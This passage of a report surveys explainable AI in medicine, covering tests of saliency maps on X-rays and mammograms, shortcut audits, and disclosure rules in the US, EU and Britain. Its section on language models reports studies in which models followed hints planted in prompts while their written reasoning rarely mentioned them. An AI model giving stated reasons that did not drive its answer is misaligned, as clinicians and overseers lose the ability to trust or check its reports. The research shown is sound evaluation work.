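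Other methods give finer detail. A gradient map marks the pixels where a tiny change would alter the score most. Guided Backprop is a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM to get a sharper picture. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the image brightens from black. Occlusion is more direct, hiding one patch at a time and recording how far the score falls.

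### Randomised models and radiologists' outlines

The simplest test checks whether a saliency map depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took a network trained to recognise everyday objects and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. By the end the network could no longer recognise anything, so a faithful map should have looked very different. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same. The unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in any picture without a trained model.

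Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so the map looked reasonable. A doctor who saw a similar map over a scan could not have told from it that the network had learned nothing about disease.

Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, which is a minimal requirement. Failing it may also be weaker evidence against a method than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that each contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and passed.

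In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the randomisation test and other tests to saliency maps for chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumonia or pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse) and made maps with eight methods. Every method failed at least one test.

One test compared the maps with experts' outlines of the abnormality, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For pneumothorax, the methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained to draw the outline scored 0.404. Arun and colleagues also averaged all the outlines in their training and validation images and used the result as the map for every patient. This average scored 0.142, as good as or better than most of the methods. The best method, XRAI, failed the randomisation test, so its maps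 could mark roughly the right area without depending much on what the network had learned. Guided Backprop passed that test here, which supports the view that the test's results depend on the images used.

To test repeatability, the researchers trained the same type of network twice and scored the similarity of the two sets of maps from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). For pneumothorax, the methods scored from 0.176 to 0.643, compared with 0.976 for the outlining network. A radiologist could see a different map for the same scan after a vendor retrains its model, even if the diagnosis stays the same. The difference may not be an error in the maps, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different cues.

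*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined the findings to provide a reference, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% worse than the benchmark group's. Its hit rate, which is how often its brightest point fell inside the reference outline, was 29.4% worse. It performed worst on lung lesions, and poorly when abnormalities were small, numerous or complex in shape. On two findings, its overlap was better than the radiologists'.

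Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the model or the map caused the misses. Suppose a network detects pneumothorax from the chest drain that doctors have already inserted to treat it. A faithful map would highlight the drain and score low. A map that always highlights the upper lung might score high whatever the network used. Agreement with a radiologist's outline therefore shows that a map is plausible, but checking whether it is faithful requires a different kind of test.

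### Hiding parts of the image

If a map is faithful, hiding the areas it marks should reduce the model's confidence faster than hiding areas at random. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested this on a breast MRI classifier by removing 5% of the image at a time and averaging the confidence that remained. The average was 0.512 for random removal and 0.336 for removal in the order Grad-CAM ranked the patches, so Grad-CAM had identified areas that the model used.

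The size of the difference depended on how the researchers removed the patches. These figures come from making the network skip them. Grad-CAM also clearly beat random removal when the researchers painted the patches white or filled them with the darkest shade in the image. But when they used a black darker than anything in the scans, the two scored almost the same, 0.355 for random removal and 0.347 for Grad-CAM. Poolpol and colleagues think the black squares disrupted the model, which had not been trained on such images. A badly designed test can therefore make a useful map look no better than random. The classifier was also weak, choosing correctly among three categories only 57% of the time on a test set of 116 samples.

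*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) separated the maps' errors from the models' errors, using three networks and 1,345 mammogram views that contained cancer. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour. In dense breasts, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the cancer or within 5 mm of it in 44% of views, compared with 58% in other breasts. About half of this gap came from differences between the cases, chiefly because cancers in dense breasts more often appeared as clusters of calcium specks, which the maps located less well.

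The maps were still largely faithful to the network. In at least 94% of views, removing the most highlighted pixels first lowered the cancer score more than removing the least highlighted ones first. Jaheen also filled in each cancer with the surrounding tissue and found that this lowered the score less in dense breasts. A map that misses a tumour may therefore correctly show that the network made little use of it. A radiologist would want to know that, but could easily conclude instead that the highlighted area is suspicious. The images came from one collection of digitised film, so the percentages may differ for modern mammograms.

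Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, did worse. Their heat maps usually show "attention", the weights that determine how much each part of the image feeds into the next step of the calculation. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, hid each of 256 patches of a chest X-ray in turn to see which affected the answers of MedGemma, a medical model from Google. The correlation between a patch's attention and its effect was slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.17 for the three main versions, and close to zero on a second set of X-rays. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so a heat map could hardly have explained its answers.

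In the same study, no map from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its highlighting inside the radiologist's outline. Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast this with Grad-CAM on two ordinary X-ray classifiers, which beat a shuffled comparison on every measure of location. But one of those classifiers put only 21% of its highlighting inside the outline, and its brightest point hit the target 37.5% of the time, compared with 44% to 51% for the best MedGemma maps, which weakens the contrast. The result from hiding patches is a stronger reason to distrust attention maps.

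Models can sometimes answer correctly without using the image. According to *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), a model may learn that certain questions about chest X-rays nearly always have the answer "yes". Training models for medicine may not solve the problem. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) found that even models built for medicine matched experts' outlines less well on medical images than on everyday photographs.

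Researchers have no agreed test of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that each test depends on a particular interpretation of what an explanation means, so anyone choosing a test has to justify it for the intended use. The most realistic tests edit an abnormality out of a scan instead of covering it with a patch. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that this is possible only for chest X-rays, because no public software can edit chosen regions of CT or MRI scans. Many studies don't test their explanations at all. Of the 14 mammography studies in the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, five judged explanations only by whether they looked plausible, and none measured how explanations affected the people reading the images.

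### Whether a language model's stated reasons drove its answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text reads like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Researchers test whether that record is accurate much as they test heat maps. They delete a fact the model cited and check whether the answer changes, alter a fact and check whether the reasoning changes, or insert a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

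Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and had them list the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed the concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3% of removals changed the answer. In one case about a newborn, GPT-4o-mini cited the baby's facial abnormalities and the mother's substance use. Removing either left the answer unchanged, but removing the heart defect changed it. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts.

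The 23.3% figure probably overstates how often the reasons were false. A doctor who diagnoses a bleed around the brain from a sudden headache, a stiff neck and blood in the spinal fluid may have used all three, even if the diagnosis would be the same without the stiff neck. Such overlap between clues may also explain the study's oddest result, that removals changed correct answers less often than wrong ones (21% against 40%). Easy questions tend to contain several clues to the right answer, and the answers did change more often on harder questions.

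Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, avoided some of this problem by examining the reasoning as well as the answer. They tested 14 models, most of them small, with edits such as reversing the severity of a condition, negating a finding or changing the patient's age. One edit changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form. The model's reasoning still discussed the acute form, and its answer didn't change. Across the models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer.

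Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping that answer was usually acceptable. Any failure was in reasoning that didn't mention the new fact, and some of those facts may not have deserved a mention. Two other results from the study are harder to dismiss. Accuracy stayed about the same when the model was asked to continue from a corrupted version of its written reasoning, and when it was asked to answer without any step-by-step reasoning. On these exam questions, the models seem to have had little need of the reasoning they wrote.

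The clearest evidence comes from tests that plant a hint in the prompt, because the researchers know what changed the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical questions. When the researchers added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, but ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. The reader got a medical argument for an answer that the model had taken from the prompt. In a clinic, a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter might have a similar effect, although a letter is less blunt than these hints.

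Afolabi and colleagues also gave the models worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, but this had almost no influence. When they deleted, one at a time, the parts of the question that the models had quoted in their reasoning, about 10% of deletions changed the answer. They describe this as a lower limit, because single deletions can't reveal parts that matter only in combination. All three models now have successors, which may behave differently.

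*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers assess medical reasoning, and notes that the study by Afolabi and colleagues was small and used only multiple-choice questions. In a real consultation, there is no list of options and the facts emerge over time. Checking that a rationale is complete and medically correct doesn't test faithfulness, because a model may write a sound rationale that had no influence on its answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) extends the tests to medical images by altering clinical details in a model's own reasoning, feeding it back, and checking whether the answer changes to match.

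Tests outside medicine give similar results. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, cite a 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite a warning that hint tests can exaggerate the problem. In their survey of recent research that used written reasoning, 14 of 35 medical papers treated the text as a way to interpret the model. Barez and colleagues support using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but want developers to test it before relying on it as an explanation.

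An unfaithful rationale can still help a doctor, who can check whether a symptom it mentions, such as a stiff neck, is in the notes and supports the diagnosis. But a hospital can't use the rationale to rule out that something else, such as the patient's sex or a remark in the referral letter, determined the answer.

### Faults found before use

Explanations have been most useful for finding faults before a system reaches patients. In the 1990s, American researchers wanted to predict which people with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network gave the best predictions. A more readable model, trained on the same records, learned the strange rule that asthma lowered the risk of death.

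Pneumonia patients with asthma really were less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they received extra treatment. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could find.

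In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) returned to these records with an interpretable model. It gives each input, such as age or blood pressure, a separate curve showing how risk changes with that input, then adds up the curves and a few terms for pairs of inputs. The model clearly showed the asthma effect and similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Doctors could remove a suspect effect directly from the model.

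External validation might have missed this fault. Other hospitals also treat asthma patients with extra care, so the model could have predicted deaths there just as accurately. The danger came from using predictions that depended on that extra care to decide who should receive it. Someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could spot this problem from the model's rules but not from its accuracy.

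DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the correct label in the training data but has nothing to do with the illness. In many early datasets, images of patients with COVID-19 came from different hospitals than images of patients without it, so a network could succeed by recognising the hospital. The networks were almost perfect on new images from the same sources but much less accurate on images from elsewhere.

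Saliency maps helped to identify the cause of that drop. They highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers place in the corner to mark left and right. To check that the model was using these areas, the researchers altered them and found that the predictions changed. They also used a generative network to turn negative images into positive ones, which revealed other differences between the sources.

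Saliency maps mark regions of an image, so they cannot identify shortcuts that have no specific location. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (2023), DeGrave and colleagues examined five classifiers that assess skin lesions for melanoma. They generated altered versions of each photograph that a classifier would rate as more benign or more malignant, and dermatologists described what differed. The classifiers responded to some features that dermatologists use, such as the lesion's pigment pattern. They also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which can vary with the camera and lighting.

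The experts in these audits could test their suspicions by altering the inputs, which a clinician with one scan and one heat map cannot do. The successes are also a selective sample, because researchers publish the faults that explanations reveal, and nobody knows how many faults such audits have missed.

### What interpretability costs in accuracy

If interpretable models were always as accurate as opaque ones, hospitals could choose them and avoid most of the problem of explanations that don't match the model. The table compares the two kinds of model on four tasks, using a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

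| Task | Study | More interpretable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting death from pneumonia | Caruana and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Predicting readiness to come off a ventilator | Jia and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Detecting 10 findings on chest X-rays | *MedicalPatchNet* | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Detecting 14 findings on chest X-rays | *MedicalPatchNet* | 0.902 | 0.911 |

The pneumonia and ventilator models both used ordinary facts from patients' records, but only the ventilator team found that using a readable model greatly reduced performance. One likely reason is that Caruana and colleagues built their pneumonia model with a method designed to be both flexible and readable, while the ventilator figure is for standard logistic regression.

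The X-ray results are more surprising, since Babic and colleagues expect simple models to fall behind on images. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a network that scores each patch of an X-ray separately and then combines the scores, so a radiologist can see how much each patch contributed. Its overall accuracy was nearly the same as a conventional network's. At the thresholds the researchers used, however, it caught 76% of abnormalities across the 14 findings, compared with 80% for the conventional network, and raised slightly fewer false alarms. The model is only partly interpretable, because each patch's score still comes from a neural network whose calculation nobody can follow.

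Comparing models by their accuracy on past records, as this table does, can also exaggerate how much performance is lost by choosing an interpretable one. If doctors removed the asthma effect from the pneumonia model, it would be safer for deciding who can go home, but its measured accuracy would probably fall slightly, because patients with asthma in those records did die less often.

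## What the rules require vendors to disclose to hospitals

The researchers who found the asthma rule had the pneumonia data and could train a readable model on it. A hospital usually can't do this for software it buys, so it depends on what the vendor discloses. In the United States, vendors of health-record software have had to supply 31 facts about each of their predictive tools since the start of 2025. That duty ends on 28 December 2026. No rule now in force in the European Union or Britain requires vendors to give hospitals an equivalent list.

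### The 31 facts on an American model card

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), imposes the disclosure duty through its certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

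A rule called HTI-1 added the model cards. It took effect on 11 March 2024, and developers had to comply from 31 December 2024 (JD Supra, *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*). The rule covers software that learns relationships from training data and uses them to predict, classify, recommend, evaluate or analyse. Sepsis alerts and readmission scores fit that definition. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, large language models probably do too, if a record vendor supplies them to support decisions.

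Earlier rules required vendors to disclose only a decision-support tool's developer, its funding, its release date and the publication behind it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists these alongside the new requirements, which ONC calls "source attributes". Vendors must write the attributes in plain language and show them on the screen or through a link. The 31 attributes for predictive tools fall into five groups.

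| What the buyer learns | Attributes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the tool and what it produces | Developer; funder; what the output value is; whether it is a prediction, a recommendation or something else | 4 |
| When to use it and when not to | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision; situations that call for caution; known risks and limits | 6 |
| What it learned from | Which patients the training data included; whether race, age and similar facts are inputs; how representative and relevant the data are; steps taken to make the output fair and reduce bias | 6 |
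| How well it performed | Who tested it on outside data, where, how and on which patients; accuracy and fairness on the developer's own data and on outside data; studies of its effect on patients | 9 |
| How the developer maintains it | How often the developer checks accuracy and fairness; results on local data; schedules for updates and corrections | 6 |

These disclosures provide transparency but do not explain individual outputs. HTI-1 also required developers to analyse and reduce the risks of their predictive tools, and to publish a summary of how they did so.

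A vendor could comply with HTI-1 and still tell a buyer little. For several attributes, including those on external validation, the rule let the developer state that the information was not available. A careful buyer could learn from that answer that nobody had tested the tool elsewhere, but the rule did not require such testing.

A card could also be complete and accurate yet mislead the buyer with a flattering overall figure, because no attribute required vendors to report a model's accuracy on data from before clinicians suspected the disease. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model did very badly on that measure.

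HTI-1 also left out many tools. ONC first proposed to cover any predictive tool that worked with certified software. After objections, it narrowed the requirement to tools that the record vendor supplies as part of its certified product, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The rule therefore required a card for Epic's sepsis model but not for San Diego's home-built COMPOSER.

### From proposal to repeal

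In December 2025, ONC proposed HTI-5, a broad deregulatory rule that would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven more. One of the revisions, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would "fully remove" the model-card requirements.

The final rule, which ONC released on 26 October 2026, is milder overall. It removes 14 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). But ONC kept to its plan for the model cards. The rule removes the requirements to display source attributes, keep them up to date, and manage risk, which included watching for drift, a loss of accuracy as patients or practices change (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

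The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's notice to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The repeal of the model card requirement takes effect on the December date, according to Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Vendors may then keep their model cards or take them down.

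ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, presents the changes as a whole as a way to reduce the burden on developers and give them more time for what providers need. Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons specific to the cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

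A large majority of commenters opposed removing the cards. Some pointed out that the main readers were hospital governance, purchasing and safety staff, not bedside clinicians. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement. According to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter that favours the rule, ONC had not seen benefits that justified the cost and thought the requirement fell on a fairly small group of developers.

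### Whether anyone read the cards

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had answered most of these arguments in a February 2026 letter opposing the proposal (California Department of Justice, 2026). He quotes ONC's claim that no public evidence showed "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any source attribute.

ONC made this claim about missing evidence when the cards had been compulsory for about a year, and it doesn't establish that nobody looked at them. By October, ONC's position had become that clinicians made little use of the cards. Nonalgorithmic and Gayed both report this, but neither they nor California's letter gives a count of how often anyone opened one.

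The letter relies instead on what providers say they want. In a survey it cites by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The coalition also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. These figures show demand, but people often don't read the information they ask for.

Even a reliable count of how often the cards are opened would not show whether they are useful. A nurse with a few moments to answer a sepsis alert has little reason to open a page about training data, but a purchasing committee might read the same page once, before signing, and reject the product because of it. A log would record that reading as one opening among thousands of ignored cards, even though it decided the purchase. A fair test would measure whether hospitals that read the cards bought better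 systems or set them up more safely.

ONC's second argument was that no published research showed that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI. California replied that providers' support for transparency was reason enough to keep the policy, and that ONC should improve cards that hospitals find hard to use. ONC seems to be right that the evidence is missing, though a year was hardly long enough to produce it.

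California has evidence that hospitals lacked the information. In 2022 Bonta's office began asking them how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in software they had bought. Many knew little about how a tool worked, because vendors treated the details as proprietary, and relied on the vendor's assurance that it was unbiased. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this made any difference. The cards were meant to solve this problem, but the inquiry began more than two years before they became compulsory, so it can't show whether they did.

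In one of the letter's examples, hospitals and insurers across the country chose patients for extra care using a program that predicted health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, and the program rated them as less needy than white patients who were equally ill. A card would have reported this bias only if the developer had tested for it. But HTI-1 required a description of the output value, and a buyer who saw that the program predicted cost could have asked whether cost was the right thing to predict.

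### Uneven rules, costs and bargaining power

ONC's third argument was that the requirement was unfair to certified developers, who complained that they had to produce cards while technology firms selling similar systems outside the programme did not. This is a real defect, partly caused by ONC's own decision to narrow HTI-1. California objected that removing the duty would hold every company to the lower standard, and that certification influences the whole market because nearly every hospital uses certified products.

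The remaining argument was cost. HHS expects HTI-5 to save $108.1 million a year, or $1.55 billion over all future years at a 7% discount rate. These estimates cover every change in the rule and don't isolate the cost of the model cards. The EHR Association (2026), which represents electronic health record vendors, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention the cards.

Section 1557, the federal rule against discrimination, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar facts. HTI-5 removes the model card that supplied this information but leaves the duty in place, so some of the work will move to hospitals. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the health sector was asking HHS for help evaluating AI tools.

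ONC treated the privacy and security criteria differently. It had planned to drop all 13, but kept them after providers warned that the burden of checking would fall on them. According to Gayed, small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. Gayed defends the distinction by arguing that buyers can't easily verify security themselves, whereas how a vendor explains its AI is a design choice that the market can judge. But the argument for keeping the security criteria applies about as well to model cards, because a small hospital can't easily verify which patients a model learned from either, and it has no more bargaining power over model cards than over encryption.

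Nonalgorithmic compares the repeal with a Medicare experiment in which the government did check on AI vendors. Medicare is using AI in six states to help decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments. In the first three months, it sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and reversed more than half of them, which raised the approval rate to 84%. The public learned this only because a campaign group sued for the records. A model card would have listed the tool's funder but not these reversal rates, which someone had to collect while the system was in use.

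### What the FDA requires of devices

ONC treats the safety of algorithms as the FDA's responsibility, but the FDA regulates only software that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers of such software must provide labelling, which includes the instructions. For a prescription device, the instructions must cover its uses, hazards, contraindications and precautions in enough detail for a licensed practitioner to use it safely.

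The public can also read a summary of many devices. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The summary describes the device and its intended use, compares it with the earlier device, and outlines the tests that support the comparison. Instead of a summary, a manufacturer can file a promise to send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks. The regulation on summaries does not specifically require information about the training data or results for separate groups of patients, and audits of published summaries have found large gaps.

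The FDA has recommended more than this. In 2024 it published transparency principles with the Canadian and British regulators, which are the source of the definition that Shick and colleagues set out. Under the principles, manufacturers should consider who needs information, why, and at what point in their work. They should also tell users about a device's performance, known biases, gaps in its data and later updates. A draft FDA guidance of January 2025 covers labelling in detail and includes a sample model card. Neither document is binding. Although the FDA draft encourages vendors to write model cards, another part of HHS proposed in the same year to stop requiring them.

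### The test of independent review

Since 2016, American law has exempted some decision-support software from device regulation. To qualify, a product must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information of the kind that clinicians normally use. It must also support recommendations to a health professional and let that professional independently review the basis for each one, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

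The brain-bleed detector in Guangzhou would fail in the United States because it analyzes scans. AMIE, as the Boston clinic used it, would have trouble passing because it shows possible diagnoses to patients. A program that suggests antibiotics to a doctor from a patient's notes and laboratory results could pass, if the doctor can see why it suggests them.

For the last test, the FDA's guidance on decision-support software recommends that developers state the intended use, users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language the logic, the data behind it and the results of validation. The software should also show the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any that are missing. The FDA thus asks for both transparency and something close to an explanation.

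In 2022 the FDA interpreted the exemption strictly, citing automation bias and lack of time as reasons for caution. It treated software that gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease as a device, and named sepsis alerts as an example. Under a more permissive revision in January 2026, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions can still fail the test, because a clinician may not have time for review.

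The exemption rests on the strong assumption that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so, and will notice when it is wrong. The legal test is whether the developer intends the software to enable this review, so nobody has to measure how often clinicians actually check. A doctor may have time to read a validation study but lack the statistical training to judge it. For a complex model, the basis shown on the screen may also be a post-hoc explanation that doesn't reflect how the model produced the recommendation, and even a careful review would probably not reveal this.

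If the assumption is wrong, the exemption removes oversight from products whose errors clinicians miss. After 28 December, such a product will have neither an FDA review nor a mandatory model card. The general rule against discrimination will still apply to the hospital, but it does not require the vendor to disclose anything.

### Instructions and human oversight in the EU

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is the closest substitute for the American list. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before it is sold. EU device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

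Article 13 of the Act requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to supply instructions that let the hospital interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the intended purpose, the accuracy the provider measured, the circumstances that could change it, and the foreseeable risks. They must also describe planned changes, maintenance and the means of human oversight. Where appropriate, they must cover performance for particular groups of patients and relevant facts about the training and test data. They must include information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable".

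Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires hospitals to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules are more demanding than the American test of independent review because the hospital has to prepare the reviewer, but they don't require anyone to show that the reviewer catches errors.

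None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date. The technical standards were running late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus package. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes software that triages emergency patients or sorts emergency calls, like the cardiac arrest tool in Copenhagen.

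The Act's scope was harder to settle than its dates, because manufacturers complained of having to satisfy both the Act and existing product law. The May agreement removed machinery from the Act's direct scope but appears to have kept medical devices in it, with a procedure for reducing duties that duplicate other law. A separate December 2025 proposal to revise the device rules would go further, moving medical devices into a category to which the Act's main duties do not apply directly. If legislators adopt it, hospitals would benefit from the requirements in Articles 13 and 14 only to the extent that the Commission wrote them into device law.

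Because of the delay, a private hospital that buys a model in 2027 may never receive Article 13 instructions for it. A system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate final deadline.

Until then, European hospitals depend on the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. It requires a device's instructions for use to cover its intended purpose, patients and users, its performance, and its remaining risks. Manufacturers have to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class of device, so most diagnostic software doesn't have one.

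### Safety cases in the NHS

Britain has no general AI law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical software under 2002 regulations based on older European directives. Manufacturers must supply the information users need to operate a device safely, taking account of the users' training and knowledge. The regulations don't mention training data or model cards. They also place much software in the lowest-risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products.

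The MHRA has dealt with AI mainly through guidance and plans for reform. It was one of the three regulators that issued the 2024 transparency principles, and its reform programme includes work on interpretability called Project Glass Box. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. Great Britain also accepts many devices certified under EU law, so a hospital there may receive instructions that a manufacturer wrote for the European market.

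The NHS in England also has a standard, DCB0129, that requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to appoint a clinician as safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and give the customer a clinical safety case report. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital to do similar work for its own setting. For a sepsis alert, the manufacturer might list a missed case as a hazard and describe the alert's known failure rate, while the hospital would consider what happens when the nurse who should see the warning is on a break. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* proposed adding explanations to these safety processes.

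NHS buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a supplier questionnaire that covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability. A safety case can give a hospital an argument about how errors could reach patients and what would stop them, which the American card lacked. But neither standard sets out a fixed list of facts about the model, so one supplier may report accuracy by age and ethnicity while another reports a single average.

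| Regime | Who must tell whom | What | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: HTI-1 | Vendor of certified record software tells its users | 31 attributes of each predictive tool it supplies | 31 December 2024; ends 28 December 2026 |
| US: Section 1557 | No duty on the vendor; the hospital must find out | Whether its tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar facts | May 2025 |
| US: FDA-regulated devices | Manufacturer tells users and, through a summary, the public | Uses, hazards and precautions; in the summary, the comparison with an earlier device and supporting tests | In force |
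| US: exempt decision support | Developer tells clinicians, as a condition of the exemption | The basis for each recommendation | Law from 2016; current guidance from January 2026 |
| EU: Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer tells the hospital | Purpose, patients, users, performance and remaining risks | May 2021 |
| EU: AI Act, medical devices | Provider tells the hospital | Accuracy, limits, risks, planned changes and oversight measures; facts about data and patient groups where appropriate | 2 August 2028, unless the revision of device law changes this |
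| EU: AI Act, emergency triage and calls | Provider tells the hospital or emergency service | The same | 2 December 2027 |
| UK: device regulations | Manufacturer tells users | Information needed for safe use | 2002 |
| England: DCB0129 | Manufacturer tells the NHS customer | Clinical safety case report, with hazards and how it controls them | Current version from 2018 |

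## What buyers receive, and what they should require

A hospital can use only the information that vendors give it or publish, whatever the law requires. Researchers have audited the published information and found that, for most products, it doesn't answer a buyer's basic questions.

### What vendors publish

The largest recent audit covers the summaries that manufacturers file with the FDA. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched 1,105 summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025 for words such as "bias", "robustness" and "interpretable". Seven researchers read the passages and decided whether they contained real evidence on any of six topics, rather than a passing mention.

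The researchers excluded 586 summaries that had no relevant evidence and reported percentages of the remaining 519. This makes the manufacturers look better, so the table also shows each figure as a share of all 1,105 summaries.

| Evidence in the summary | Summaries | Share of 519 | Share of 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, such as repeated measurements or noisy data | 299 | 58% | 27% |
| Tests at several sites, on several machines or on outside data | 174 | 34% | 16% |
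| Usability, such as tests with clinicians | 136 | 26% | 12% |
| Fairness, such as results for separate patient groups | 130 | 25% | 12% |
| Traceability, such as records of data, versions and checks | 43 | 8% | 4% |
| Explanations, such as saliency maps | 18 | 3% | 2% |

Evidence on fairness rose from 13% of the 519 summaries in 2021 to 34% in 2025. Evidence on usability, where a buyer would first look to find out whether clinicians have tried out an explanation feature, fell from 36% to 16% over the same years, and much of it only cited a general engineering standard.

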